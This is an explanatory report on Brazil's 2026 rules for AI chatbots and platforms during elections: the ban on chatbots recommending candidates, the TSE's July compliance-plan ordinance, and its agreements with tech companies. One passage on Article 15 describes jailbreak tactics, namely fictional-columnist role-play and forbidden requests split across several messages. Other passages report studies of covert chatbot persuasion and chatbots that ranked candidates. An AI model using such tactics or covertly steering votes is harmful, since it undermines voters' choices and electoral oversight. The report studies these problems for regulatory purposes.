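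Nascimento (2026) argued in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* that Brazil had the rule but lacked public tests of whether chatbots obeyed it. ITS Rio partly fills this gap with an archive of chatbot answers, collected daily, on the presidential race and all 27 contests for governor. Researchers, journalists and public bodies can request access. However, the answers come through the companies' developer interfaces, so they may differ from what a voter sees in the app.

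### Can a chatbot change a vote?

The best evidence for the ban concerns AI that openly tries to persuade. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Hidden persuasion appears to be much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

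These results support the ban on recommending a vote better than they support objections to the order in which a chatbot names candidates. The effect on an election also depends on how many people use chatbots for information. A 2025 survey by Aláfia Lab, cited by Boselli and colleagues, found that 9.7% of Brazilians did, rising to 13.3% among those aged 25 to 34. If a hidden slant shifted the vote among all those users by one point in the same direction, the national result would shift by about a tenth of a point.

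Open advocacy by chatbots could matter more, but only if they all favored the same side. In Ekō's test, Grok told each voter to choose the candidate who already matched their politics. That may harden people's views, but much of the effect would cancel out across the country.

Neither experiment measured votes, and the effects may differ in Brazil. Most Brazilians already had firm opinions about Lula and the Bolsonaro family, which would make them harder to persuade than people asked about an economic policy. Voters may be easier to persuade about candidates for deputy, whom many barely know. Chatbots may also be least reliable on the races where voters most need help. In July, ITS Rio found more false information in answers about governors than in those about the presidency, especially for states in the North and Northeast.

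Tests of chatbots do not transfer easily between countries. On 13 April 2025, the day of Ecuador's presidential run-off, Curvale asked five AI models who would win and whom to vote for. Meta's Llama refused to answer, while DeepSeek predicted a winner and gave tactical voting advice. In Brazil a year later, DeepSeek ranked candidates less often than any other chatbot in ITS Rio's May round, and Meta AI ranked them every time. Borges raises the related problem that much research on political bias relies on abstract ideological scales or tests designed for English-speaking countries. Borges instead compared four chatbots' answers to 22 political questions with those of Brazilians in the country's 2022 election survey.

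### Enforcing the rule against AI companies

Fernando Neisser, an electoral lawyer, told Courthouse News that the electoral courts could get content removed in one or two hours, while an ordinary court might take a month (*Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*). He attributed this partly to working relations with social networks, built since 2018 through memorandums, exchanges of information and compliance with rulings. "That does not yet exist with OpenAI, for example," he said when the rules came out in March. He expected the courts to build such relations with AI companies next, but probably too late for the 2026 election. The court did sign agreements with some AI companies before the vote.

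Even with a good relationship, a chatbot's answer would be harder to police than a post, because it appears on one person's screen and the next user may get a different one. Removing it achieves little unless the company also changes how the system responds.

João Victor Archegas, a researcher at ITS Rio, told Courthouse News that the ban could require structural changes, because companies would struggle to build a separate version of a model just for the election. He also thought it would be very difficult to make foreign platforms follow Brazilian rules. In March, Meta AI was declining to choose between candidates, which suggests that the technical problem is manageable, at least for blunt refusals. It is much harder to build a chatbot that gives useful political information without ever favouring anyone.

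### Support for the ban and the case for free information

Artigo 19, the Brazilian branch of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, supports the ban. In their technical note, Boselli and colleagues called it "very welcome". Artigo 19, IRIS and Aláfia Lab had all proposed rules of this kind to the court, so Boselli and colleagues were not neutral observers. They argue that chatbots invent convincing falsehoods and repeat material written by other AI systems, which compounds errors. Voters get personalised answers in private, so it is hard for anyone else to notice mistakes or unequal treatment.

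The privacy of chatbot conversations is a good reason to regulate chatbots differently from newspapers, whose bias anyone can read and criticise. The argument about falsehoods supports the ban less well, because the ban targets favouritism rather than false statements. A chatbot could comply by refusing to answer any political question, which would leave voters no better informed.

The main objection to the rule is that companies worried about liability may block harmless questions along with requests for advice. Voters without the time to read several government programmes could then lose a convenient way to compare them. The ban also applies when an adult knowingly asks for an opinion and is free to ignore it.

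Supporters can reply that the paragraph still allows factual answers, and that voters can get opinions from friends, journalists and the candidates. A few companies answering millions of people in private also have influence that no friend has. DeepSeek's response to a question in May was a workable compromise. It declined to name the best candidate for governor of São Paulo but suggested comparing the candidates' plans and checking the electoral courts' websites. A good summary would have been more helpful, but the vaguer the rule remains, the more reason companies have to offer nothing more than this.

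The ban is also open to challenge because the court's rule-making power is limited. An AI company could argue that no statute prohibits its chatbot from giving an opinion. Ana Paula de Barcellos, a law professor at Rio de Janeiro State University, told Courthouse News that AI in campaigns was "largely uncharted territory". The court's best defense would be to cite its duty to regulate online campaigning, but that duty is easier to apply to a campaign's advertisement than to a private reply to a voter's question.

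## The July 2026 ordinance: compliance plans for platforms and AI services

In July 2026 the TSE's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, ordered large platforms and AI services to explain in writing how they would follow the election rules. Ordinance 463, dated 27 July, took effect when the court published it on 30 July. It sets out what each provider's compliance plan must contain, how the court reviews it and what happens to a company that files nothing. The plans were due on 16 August, the day the campaign opened, which gave providers seventeen days to prepare.

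### Who decided what

Nunes Marques issued the ordinance alone. The preamble to the TSE's *Portaria nº 463* (2026) cites only one authority, article 125-B of Resolution 23.610, which gives the court's president the power to regulate the plans. The full bench does not appear to have voted on any AI measure in July. It had approved article 125-B in March, along with the other changes to the advertising rules.

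The seven judges created the duty to file a plan, and their president, Nunes Marques, filled in the details almost five months later. It is therefore misleading to say that "the court approved" new AI rules in July. Macia's *TSE impõe regras a Big Techs para plano de conformidade eleitoral* (2026) correctly attributes the decision to Nunes Marques. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE manda big techs explicarem moderação de conteúdo eleitoral* (2026) does too, but says he signed it on 28 July, a day after the date on the document.

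An ordinance may only put a resolution into practice, so a company could challenge any requirement that went further than the March text. An ordinance is also easier to change, because the court's president can replace it with another one, while amending the resolution takes a public hearing and a vote.

### The duties behind the plans

Most of the duties the plans cover date from 2024. Article 9-D requires providers to offer complaint channels, carry out election-year risk assessments and improve their recommendation systems. It covers claims that are seriously out of context as well as plainly false ones.

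Article 9-D also requires providers that find such a claim to remove or restrict it, stop any paid promotion and cut off the income it earns, without waiting for a judge. IDP's *Integridade da Informação nas Eleições e Plataformas Digitais* (2026), a research report from a Brazilian university, calls these "positive duties", meaning a platform can break the rules by doing nothing. *Entre o discurso e a prática*, an article from the same research project, studies how the resolution holds providers to account and what mechanisms exist to enforce it.

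Article 9-E makes providers jointly liable for certain material they leave online during the election period, such as unlabelled AI content. The list of such material now has seven entries. The article also requires a dedicated channel for requests from candidates and parties.

The March resolution added a further removal duty for boosted (paid) posts. If a boosted post contains election disinformation, encourages anti-democratic acts or amounts to political violence against women, the provider must take it down without a court order. It must also tell the user why and offer an appeal. A user who loses the appeal can ask a judge to restore the post, but has to show that it was lawful. Boselli and colleagues welcomed these protections as the first of their kind in Brazilian election rules, but thought the resolution missed an opportunity by not extending them to ordinary posts.

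Before 2026, the TSE could judge individual posts but had no regular means of checking whether a company's systems worked. Article 125-B provides one through compliance plans, in which every measure must have a deadline, an expected result and a method for achieving it.

### The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on platform liability

The TSE's 2024 liability rules departed from the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, which had generally tied liability to disobeying a court order. Poffo, Archegas and Furtado examined whether the 2014 law and the Constitution allowed the TSE to do this in *The General Platform Liability Regime*.

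The Supreme Federal Court weakened part of this objection in June 2025, when it held that the 2014 rule no longer protected users' rights enough. Platforms can now be liable for many kinds of unlawful content after a user complains, even without a court order. They also have a "duty of care" to prevent the mass circulation of especially serious material. Chambers' *Brazilian Supreme Court Modifies the Internet Civil Framework and Expands Platform Liability* predicted that companies would have to spend heavily on lawyers and moderation, because they must now judge whether a post is lawful and may have to pay if they get it wrong.

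The ruling left the special election rules in place, so the TSE's stricter duties apply during a campaign. Companies can no longer argue that these duties conflict with a general requirement for a court order, but they could still argue that the TSE exceeded its rule-making powers.

*Portaria do TSE pode incentivar remoção preventiva de conteúdos* (Rechmann and Ramalho, 2026) describes the ordinance as inspired by the Supreme Federal Court's ruling. The influence is clearest in the exemptions. The ruling kept the old rule for email and closed video meetings, and Nunes Marques used nearly the same words to exempt those services from filing plans. Chambers reports that critics faulted the ruling for treating technology giants and other companies alike, a problem Nunes Marques avoided.

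### Who had to file

The duty to file depends on what a service does and how many people use it. It covers platforms where users can publish or share political content, even if they do not sell political advertising. It also covers search engines, generative AI services, and messaging apps that have public channels, open groups or broadcast lists of unlimited reach.

Providers must file a plan if they have more than five million monthly active users in Brazil, counted across all services of the same corporate group. A little-used chatbot is therefore covered if its owner also runs a large social network. X, for instance, filed a plan under the ordinance for the 2026 election (X Brasil, *Plano de Conformidade*, 2026). An independent chatbot with three million users would have to file only if the TSE decided that it could significantly affect the election and asked for a simplified plan.

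The ordinance exempts email, closed meetings, non-profit encyclopedias, scientific archives, sites for sharing open-source software, and services that mainly offer edited or licensed material. Macia gives Microsoft Teams, Wikipedia and news sites as examples. These services must still obey the election rules that apply to them, but they do not have to describe in advance how they will do it.

A corporate group may file a single plan for several services as long as the plan identifies what applies to each. This requirement matters for a company like Meta because a public Facebook post, a WhatsApp channel and an answer from Meta AI create different risks. A description of how Facebook moderates posts would reveal little about Meta AI.

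### What a plan must contain

Article 4 of the ordinance rules out general commitments, statements of intent and abstract descriptions of internal policy. A company's own statement is also not enough to prove compliance. Article 7 bars providers from merely restating a legal duty as the expected result.

One duty is to remove false claims about the voting process. A plan must explain how the provider identifies these claims, who or what decides on removal, when a person reviews the decision and how the provider can slow a fast-spreading post during review. It must also describe any work with fact-checkers and how the provider measures errors, including the share of posts it flags wrongly and how often identical copies return after removal.

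The plan also covers groups of accounts that conceal their coordination. Providers must distinguish these networks from ordinary organised campaigning, explain how they detect them and notify the TSE of dangerous ones. Failing to detect a particular network is not in itself a breach.

Companies that sell boosting must show how they make advertisers declare AI content, how they check the declaration and how they attach it to the advertisement's record. If the electoral courts find paid election content on a service that refuses political advertising, the provider takes on the same duties as companies that sell such advertising, unless its compliance plan documents the precautions it had already taken.

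The ordinance also calls for a risk assessment that ranks each danger by likelihood, gravity and reach. The assessment must cover what the provider could do about extremely serious content that spreads rapidly over a voting weekend. For recommendation systems, the provider must list the main signals that determine how widely political posts circulate, along with any changes planned for the election.

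All this is a lot to prepare in seventeen days, even for a company with staff in Brazil. If a figure depended on events during the campaign, Nunes Marques let providers promise to monitor it and supply the number later. For compliance with court orders, they could give a target rate, since judges set the deadline in each order.

### What AI services had to show

Article 15 requires companies that run chatbots to explain how they comply with the March restrictions. They must describe the safeguards that stop their systems from recommending a vote, and from giving opinions, making comments or producing content that favours a candidate or party. They must also explain how they prevent sexual images of candidates and election advertising that amounts to political violence against women.

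The plans must also cover deliberate attempts to get round these controls. A user might ask a chatbot to play a fictional columnist who endorses a candidate, or spread a forbidden request over several harmless-looking messages. Each plan must explain how the company prevents, detects and blocks such attempts, and state how often it tests its safeguards before and during the election period.

Some of the ordinance's wording is narrower than the resolution it enforces. The March ban covers ranking and prioritising candidates, as well as recommending them. Article 15 refers to the whole ban, but its list of safeguards omits ranking. A company could describe in detail how its chatbot refuses to endorse anyone without addressing the much harder problem of which candidates it names and in what order. This omission is serious because ITS Rio had often found chatbots ranking candidates.

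The resolution and the ordinance also differ on sexual images. The resolution bars AI services from making any such image of a candidate, while the questions in article 15 cover only "non-consensual" content. The wider ban remains in force because an ordinance cannot narrow a resolution. But a company might build its safeguards around the questions in the plan.

Article 15 does not require a company to explain how it prevents factual mistakes by its chatbot, such as Perplexity's denial of the 2026 presidential election. A careful company could cover such mistakes in its general risk assessment.

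The same article requires providers to explain how they identify and label synthetic content in unpaid posts on social networks, what the label looks like and how visible it is. These explanations could show whether a platform looks for AI content itself or relies on users to declare it. The ordinance does not prescribe either method.

### An automatic switch for the restricted period

Article 16 requires providers to describe how they automatically enforce the ban on new AI content showing candidates and public figures around the vote. The same mechanism must suspend chatbots and avatars that are not identified as such and switch off paid advertisements when the rules require it. Providers must also have a backup plan in case the mechanism fails, with a named level of responsibility and a maximum time for manual shutdown.

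The article requires providers to prevent differences in location, system time or interface from creating accidental exceptions. Brazil has four time zones, but polling stations across the country close at 5 p.m. Brasília time. The western state of Acre is two hours behind Brasília, so a restriction timed by the clock on each user's phone would start two hours late there. Differences between interfaces could leave an advertisement on the website after it disappears from the app.

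Nunes Marques did not settle in the ordinance whether the period begins at 8 a.m. or 5 p.m. on the Thursday before the vote. Engineers have to enter a specific hour, so each provider had to choose one or ask the court.

An automatic switch also works much better for advertisements than for ordinary posts. A platform knows which posts are paid for, and advertisers must declare their use of AI, so the platform can stop AI advertisements at a set time. With an unpaid video, the platform must first work out whether it is synthetic, whether it shows a candidate or public figure and whether it is new. The March resolution provides no reliable way to do this. If nobody has labelled the video and the detection software misses it, the switch will not stop it.

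### Public information, trade secrets and audits

Each company files one plan with a public part and a restricted part. The public part must explain each measure in terms that voters and civil society groups can understand, and give an overall result. The restricted part can include test methods, operating records, detailed data and the criteria a system uses to classify content.

A provider may not hide an entire measure. At a minimum, the public must be able to learn that it exists, roughly how it works, which duty it serves and how well it performed over a given period. Only designated TSE staff and collaborators may open restricted files, and the court must log who does.

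In exceptional cases, a company can refuse to give information even to the TSE. It must identify exactly what it is withholding and cite one of the permitted reasons: the information is a trade or industrial secret, a foreign law forbids disclosing it, or it is technically impossible to put into words or documents. The last reason seems to have been written with AI in mind. A company can describe how it trained and tested a language model, but may be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

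The court's president decides whether to accept the refusal. If he accepts it, the company suffers no consequence for that item. If he rejects it, the TSE publicly records a partial failure to comply, naming the missing item and the company's reason for withholding it. The ordinance provides no further way to compel disclosure, so a company may prefer this public record to revealing a valuable secret. However, the president can reject refusals that together would leave the court unable to supervise the provider.

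He can also order a technical audit. The ordinance twice calls these audits "independent", but under the article that creates the power, the TSE conducts them itself. They are therefore independent of the company but not of the court, which wrote the rules and will judge the plan. The order must define the audit's limits, and auditors are not allowed to see information about other companies. The ordinance sets no deadline for completing an audit, so one ordered in September could easily have finished after the vote.

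The strictest confidentiality applies to tests of AI safeguards. Under Article 15, their specific results stay in the restricted layer, and companies do not have to include them in the final report. Jornal de Brasília's headline on the ordinance highlighted the secrecy about AI data.

There are good reasons to withhold some of these details. People could use a published list of the prompts that defeated a chatbot's controls to defeat them again. If a platform published its threshold for treating accounts as a coordinated network, the network's organisers could stay just below it. Rivals could also learn from detailed descriptions of how a system was built, and a company that feared this might give the court as little as possible.

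None of these reasons applies to a simple failure rate. A company could disclose that its chatbot recommended a candidate in 3% of 10,000 test conversations without showing anyone how to prompt a recommendation. The general rule on public results arguably requires such a figure, but companies could cite the exception for test results to leave it out. Voters would then depend on outside tests like ITS Rio's and couldn't compare them with the companies' own.

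### What happens to a provider that misses the deadline

A provider that files nothing gets a notice giving it five working days to correct this. The TSE lists the provider on its website as having failed to file and supervises it directly, which allows the court to request the missing information one category at a time. The provider has at least ten working days to answer each request, and can get up to five more if the request is technically complex.

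Suppose a social network with eight million Brazilian users missed the deadline and the TSE notified it the next day. The dates below assume that the court waited for the five days to pass before making its first request, and they exclude weekends and the Independence Day holiday on 7 September.

| Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sunday 16 August | The deadline passes and the campaign opens |
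| Monday 17 August | The TSE notifies the provider |
| Monday 24 August | The five working days end |
| Tuesday 25 August | The TSE makes its first request |
| Wednesday 9 September | The answer is due |
| Wednesday 16 September | The answer is due if the provider gets the full extension |
| Friday 18 September | The TSE finds the answer plainly inadequate and asks again |
| Friday 2 October | The second answer is due |
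| Sunday 4 October | First round of voting |

The second answer would arrive two days before the vote, after the restricted period had begun. Another extension would move the deadline to 9 October. The procedure does not require the network to suspend its service or any AI feature in the meantime.

The ordinance makes direct supervision automatic and appears to apply it from the moment the deadline passes, so the TSE could have saved some time by sending its first request with the notice on 17 August. The answer would then have been due on 31 August. Even then, there would have been time for only two or three exchanges before the first round, provided the court's staff read each answer within a few days.

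The timetable was tight even for companies that filed on time. MidiaNews' *TSE aperta fiscalização de big techs; tempo e equipe são gargalos* (2026), a report by Renata Galf of the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo, warned that changes ordered by the court might come late or have no effect, because the campaign was already under way. Folha asked how many people would review the plans, but the TSE did not answer. People working at the court expected the review to start with companies that sell boosting.

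### Consequences without a fine

The ordinance sets no fine of its own because the court cannot create penalties. The strongest consequence for a company that files no compliance plan is losing the right to sell boosting for election campaigns.

| What the provider did | Public listing | Direct supervision | Selling election boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed on time, review unfinished | No | Possible if the plan has serious defects | Provisionally allowed |
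| Filed nothing | Yes | Automatic | Barred |
| Filed late | Ends when the TSE receives the plan | Unclear | Barred until the TSE approves the plan |
| Filed on time, but the TSE rejected the plan | Not provided for | Possible during the review | Permission revoked |

These rules give companies a strong reason to file a plan by 16 August, even a thin one. A company that files on time can sell boosting provisionally while the TSE reviews its plan, but one that files late is barred until the review ends, even if its plan is thorough. The ordinance sets no time limit for the review, so much of the campaign might be over before the TSE rejects a thin plan.

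A drafting mistake also makes it unclear when direct supervision of late filers ends. One paragraph of article 25 ends it as soon as the court receives the plan, while the next continues it until the review is complete. The second rule is more useful to the court, which would otherwise lose its power to make requests before knowing whether the plan was adequate.

Losing permission matters only to companies that sell election boosting. MidiaNews names Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, among the few that the measure could affect. A chatbot company with no political advertising that ignored the deadline would face only a listing on the public list and a series of requests for information.

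Even against Meta, the court's president would need strong reasons to use the sanction. Withdrawing permission in September would stop candidates across the country from promoting posts on Facebook and Instagram, including those who had obeyed every rule. Smaller campaigns that depended on cheap online advertising might suffer more than Meta.

Being named on the TSE's website could embarrass a company that wants good relations with the court, but would probably matter little to one already in open conflict with Brazilian judges. The answers companies give under direct supervision are useful because they can serve as evidence in later proceedings. If a platform told the court that it could remove a fake in one hour and then left one online for two days, a complainant could quote that answer against it.

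Article 30 also allows parties, candidates and prosecutors to go to court over a breach of the ordinance. Any fine would have to be based on existing law. The liability rules in article 9-E apply separately, so a provider with an approved plan could still be liable for failing to remove an unlabelled deepfake.

### Urgent warnings and the December report

Providers must update their plans within 48 hours of any substantial change in their services or the risks those services create. A company that launched a new video generator in mid-September, for example, would have to tell the court how it planned to control the tool.

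Providers have longer to report an emergency. They must notify the president of the court within three days of discovering an extraordinary risk to the election. That is too slow for the final weekend, because a platform that found a large deepfake operation on the Friday before the vote could wait until Monday to report it, after the polls had closed. The duty to remove unlawful content would still apply immediately, but the court might lose the chance to warn voters or alert other platforms.

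Each company must submit a final report on how it carried out its plan by 19 December, almost eight weeks after the run-off. It must compare the results with what it promised and explain any significant differences. It must also give the number of moderation measures it took on its own initiative, by category, and describe the coordinated networks it found, the work it passed to fact-checkers and any technical failures.

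These reports will come too late to affect the 2026 campaign, but they should help the court write better rules for later elections. The ordinance requires a simple structure that allows comparison from one election to the next. Comparing companies may be harder, because each chooses many of its own measures and methods of calculation. For example, two platforms could both report a 95% success rate even if one counted every post that users complained about and the other counted only posts its software had already flagged.

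The required totals could also mislead on their own. A platform that removed 100,000 posts may have been diligent, may have been careless with lawful speech, or may have hosted a lot of disinformation. Error rates and successful appeals would help readers tell the difference. Plans must refer to the rate of false alarms, so the reports ought to include it, but the list of compulsory contents does not mention posts that a company restored after removing them by mistake.

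### A looser final text and more power for one judge

Jornal de Brasília's *TSE afrouxa regras para big techs em nova versão de portaria* (2026) reported that the court loosened the rules for large technology companies while preparing the ordinance and gave more of the decisions to Nunes Marques. He took suggestions from the platforms before issuing the ordinance.

The final text lets companies choose their own technical methods, withhold trade secrets and omit any detail the court does not strictly need to check compliance, all concessions they would have wanted. The contradiction over late plans and the "independent" audits run by the TSE may be left over from earlier versions, but the published text alone is not enough to confirm this.

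Consulting the platforms was reasonable, since they know how their systems work and demands they could not meet would have produced little useful information. But the supervised companies had an interest in weaker rules. The public could comment on the March resolution at hearings, and the TSE published its response to each suggestion. The law does not require the same process for an ordinance.

Nunes Marques also kept nearly all the decisions for the court's presidency. The president rules on refusals, orders audits, demands changes, approves or rejects plans and settles any matter the ordinance does not cover. The ordinance does not provide for the other six judges to review these decisions, though a company might still try to bring a dispute before the full bench.

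This would be a lot of discretion for any judge, and it was especially sensitive in 2026 because Nunes Marques had been appointed to the Supreme Federal Court by Jair Bolsonaro, whose son Flávio was running for president. Bolsonaro's opponents could see favouritism if Nunes Marques went easy on a platform popular with the right, and Bolsonaro's supporters could see bias against them if he punished it. A collective decision would have been easier to defend.

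On the other hand, seven judges could hardly review hundreds of pages of technical material during a campaign. A single office can answer companies faster and treat them more consistently. The ordinance also does not let the president order the removal of particular posts, which remains a matter for judges hearing individual cases. He must also give reasons before revoking a company's permission to sell boosting, or placing it under direct supervision because of defects in its plan.

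Outside advice may help, but it does not give the advisers any power. In August the court created a council of specialists from ten fields to advise its presidency on disinformation and AI, according to the TSE's *TSE cria conselho para acompanhar desinformação e uso de inteligência artificial* (2026). The ordinance also allows, but does not require, the president to set up a monitoring commission with companies, academics and civil society groups for the riskiest periods. The commission's outside members may not see restricted information.

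### Pressure to remove too much

Other critics thought the ordinance would restrict speech too much. Lawyers consulted by Rechmann and Ramalho feared that platforms would delete lawful posts to look efficient. Peterson Vivan, an electoral lawyer, objected that a company deciding alone what is "plainly false" takes over a task that has historically belonged to judges, and that its incentives could lead it to err in either direction.

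Nunes Marques anticipated part of this criticism. Under Article 7, expected results are not fixed targets for removing content, and providers can respond to a doubtful post in milder ways, such as adding context or limiting how far it spreads. They must also describe their safeguards for lawful content. A platform could in principle file an acceptable plan under which it deletes very little.

Providers still have a stronger incentive to remove posts than to leave them up, because they may be liable for failing to take down unlawful material, while the ordinance sets no specific consequence for deleting a lawful post. Suppose a user writes that a voting machine in her town broke down and that officials covered it up. She may be right about the breakdown but have invented the cover-up. A moderator with thousands of posts to review will often find it safer to remove the whole post than to investigate.

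This pressure comes mainly from the liability rules of 2024 and the Supreme Federal Court's ruling, so withdrawing the ordinance would not remove it. The plans could even help by showing how often companies make mistakes, if the court gives as much attention to wrongful removals as to harmful posts that stay online. Meta and Google declined to discuss the new rules with Rechmann and Ramalho, who received no reply from the other companies they approached.

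André Boselli of Artigo 19, a critic of the March resolution's burden-of-proof rule, was more hopeful about the compliance plans. He told Folha that they could serve as a laboratory for election governance, for Brazil and other countries. But he doubted that companies could fulfil all of such an ambitious ordinance in one election, and wanted the court to decide which risks mattered most. The ordinance adjusts its requirements to each provider's size and influence but otherwise sets no such priorities.

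## Agreements with technology companies and the plans they filed

Alongside its binding rules, the TSE made voluntary agreements with technology companies. Seven platforms agreed to memoranda of understanding with the court in July 2026, and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs signed one in August. The July agreements deal mostly with official information about voting and contain little about AI.

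### The meeting of 16 July

Nunes Marques met the companies in Brasília eleven days before the date on his compliance-plan ordinance. According to *TSE firma cooperação com big techs e empresas de IA* (Kaucz, 2026), the meeting lasted about 15 minutes and only he spoke. Meta, Google, TikTok, X, Telegram, LinkedIn and the short-video app Kwai accepted memoranda. OpenAI, Anthropic and ElevenLabs joined the court's permanent programme against disinformation, which dates from 2021. The court expected Microsoft to formalise a partnership within days.

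Joining the programme commits a company to less than a memorandum does. Gusmão (2026) explains in *Eleições 2026* that companies join by signing a membership form, while the memoranda set out specific actions for each platform. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore did not commit to specific actions for ChatGPT and Claude at the meeting. Kaucz does not name the makers of DeepSeek and Perplexity as participants, though ITS Rio had found that these chatbots also ranked candidates. X accepted a memorandum, but the text does not mention its chatbot, Grok.

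Kaucz reports that one group within the TSE thought the companies were doing too little about fraudulent content, especially sexual deepfakes. Nunes Marques pressed the companies to get better at finding fake profiles and synthetic content. He also assured them that the court did not want to impose an official version of controversial subjects or limit their autonomy.

According to the electronic signatures on six of the memoranda, X, Telegram and Google signed that day, TikTok and Kwai signed the next morning, and LinkedIn signed on 21 July. Nunes Marques signed all six on 23 July, when they took effect. They run until 31 December and involve no payment, and either side can leave at any time with written notice.

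### What the platforms promised

Most of the promises help voters find official information. Under the TSE's memorandum with TikTok (2026), the app provides a page about voting and the auditing of the voting machines. It also attaches an "election label" to posts it identifies as election-related. The label only links to that page and could appear on a genuine speech or a deepfake, but it is easy to confuse with the AI label that article 9-B requires.

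In its 2026 memorandum with the TSE, X agrees to make its "best efforts" to show links to official information on its home page and in election searches. The memorandum also lists Community Notes, which volunteers write to add context to posts. A note appears only if enough contributors with different viewpoints rate it useful, and X does not control or edit the wording. Because voters are so divided over Lula and the Bolsonaro family, contributors might take too long to agree on a note or might never agree.

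Under the TSE's memorandum with Telegram (2026), the TSE may build an official bot at its own expense, although Gusmão reports that Telegram will create it. Telegram offers access to its programming interface and technical advice. The bot could ask voters which city they live in and send them notices for their region.

Google agreed to feature civic apps in its app store and to open a page in August with data on election searches, according to the TSE's memorandum with Google (2026). It also offered Project Shield, a free service that protects websites from attacks that flood them with traffic. The memorandum does not mention YouTube or Gemini, the Google services where AI content is most likely to cause trouble.

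The TSE's memorandum with LinkedIn (2026) commits the network to removing fake accounts and coordinated inauthentic behaviour under its own policies. LinkedIn will also publish its half-yearly transparency report in Portuguese. Under the TSE's memorandum with Kwai (2026), the company hosts live broadcasts about the election and trains political parties to use the app properly, but this training does not entitle a party to greater reach or special treatment.

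Gusmão considers Meta's agreement the broadest. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp, and includes official messages to users through a tool called "Megafone". The court can use WhatsApp's business software to write to voters directly. Meta also makes available its Ad Library, which shows who paid for a political advertisement, how much they spent and how many people it reached.

Meta's most useful promise may be a channel for reporting mass messaging on WhatsApp. Private messages are exempt from the advertising rules, but reports of mass messaging could expose an organised operation without anyone having to read the messages.

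The agreements also provide for training, mainly for court staff. In a speech launching "TSE Facilita", a separate project with the platforms, Nunes Marques credited the court's disinformation office and its training school, led by Justice Cristiano Zanin.

Of the six memoranda signed in July, only X's and Google's mention AI. The two companies agree, in nearly identical clauses, to exchange information, technical knowledge and good practice on the deceptive use of AI. Neither company commits to look for AI content, label it or block it during the restricted period.

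### How the court reports a post

The memoranda give the TSE a way to report content to a company without a court order. Most use the court's Electoral Disinformation Alert System (SIADE). Under the LinkedIn memorandum, which describes the process in the most detail, the TSE first screens a report against its public record of earlier decisions. If it finds possible disinformation about the electoral process, it forwards the report with the exact web address and notifies LinkedIn by email. LinkedIn then decides what to do under its own policies.

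The other companies agreed to different terms, which matter when the court reports an AI video.

| Company | Where reports go | Standard for reports | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X's own email address | X's rules | 24 hours |
| Telegram | SIADE | Resolution 23.610 | None stated |
| Kwai | SIADE | Resolution 23.610 | None stated |
| TikTok | A channel chosen by TikTok | TikTok's policies and the law | None stated |
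| Google | SIADE | Google's policies | None stated |
| LinkedIn | SIADE | LinkedIn's policies | None stated |

If someone posted a new, correctly labelled AI video of a candidate on both Kwai and X two days before the vote, it would break the restricted-period rule in Resolution 23.610 and could therefore be reported through Kwai's channel. Under the memorandum with X, the video would be judged only by X's own rules. If it complied with them, X could leave it online without breaching the agreement, but would still have to remove it under the resolution.

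X is the only one of the six companies with a response time. It has 24 hours to receive and process a report, but that limit doesn't cover removing the post. If the TSE reported a fake at 6 p.m. on the Saturday before the first round, X could respond as late as 6 p.m. on Sunday, an hour after the polls closed. A court order would probably be faster, since the electoral lawyer Fernando Neisser estimated that removal through the electoral courts takes one or two hours.

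X, TikTok, Google and LinkedIn also require the URL of each post. This prevents vague complaints, but it makes the channel slow when hundreds of accounts have copied a clip, because the court would have to list every copy unless the company chose to search for the rest itself.

### Forbidden voices and registered faces

The agreement with ElevenLabs deals with AI more directly. Nunes Marques and Mateusz Staniszewski, the company's chief executive, signed the memorandum on 3 August, according to the TSE's *Extrato de Memorando de Entendimento nº 26/2026* (2026), a notice in the official gazette. The agreement is free of charge and runs until 31 December.

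The TSE's *Eleições 2026* (2026) describes the central measure, a list of "forbidden voices" belonging to candidates and electoral authorities. Blocking systems of this kind generally rely on speaker recognition. The operator collects recordings of each protected person, and software turns them into a voiceprint, a set of numbers that represents how the voice sounds. When a customer uploads a recording to clone, the software makes a voiceprint of it and compares that voiceprint with those on the list. If the match is close enough, the system blocks the cloning.

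The difficult choice in any such system is how close a match has to be. A low threshold would block customers who happen to sound like a candidate, while a high one could let through a recording slightly altered in pitch or speed. The problem grows with the number of protected voices, which is large in a general election. Good recordings of a president's voice are easy to find, but an unknown candidate for state deputy may have published only a few noisy clips.

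A list of candidates and electoral authorities would also leave out journalists, whom some of the 2024 deepfakes impersonated. It would not cover politicians who were not running, such as Jair Bolsonaro, even though his voice might be valuable to a campaign.

Even a perfect list works only on ElevenLabs' own service. Someone could use a competitor's product, or download an open model and run it on a home computer, where no company checks the request. A skilled impersonator could also imitate a voice without AI. The list also doesn't remove cloned audio that is already circulating.

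The ElevenLabs agreement still has some value because it makes one of the easiest ways to clone a candidate's voice harder. Legal experts cited by The Rio Times had complained that the March rules put the burden of enforcement on social networks rather than AI developers. Those rules forbid campaigns from using a candidate's cloned voice, but do not expressly require the makers of cloning tools to refuse to produce it. The agreement partly fills that gap by acting before a recording reaches WhatsApp, where it is almost impossible to withdraw.

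Google's tool for candidates, Likeness ID, scans YouTube for possible deepfakes after they are published. The TSE and Google announced it on 26 August, ten days into the campaign, according to ThreatCluster's *TSE and Google Launch Tool to Combat Deepfakes in Elections* (2026). Candidates prove their identity with official documents and a selfie and register their image. The tool then notifies them when it finds their face in a video.

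This helps candidates who cannot afford staff to search YouTube, but it protects only those who register and give Google their documents and a picture of their face. A face match also does not prove that a video is fake, let alone unlawful. A candidate's face also appears in genuine news reports and in opponents' legitimate criticism, so someone still has to watch the video and decide.

### From memoranda to compliance plans

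The memoranda did not replace the compliance plans, which large providers had to file by 16 August. On 3 August, InfoMoney's *Big techs apresentam medidas para combater fake news* (2026) reported that big technology companies were presenting their measures under pressure from the court.

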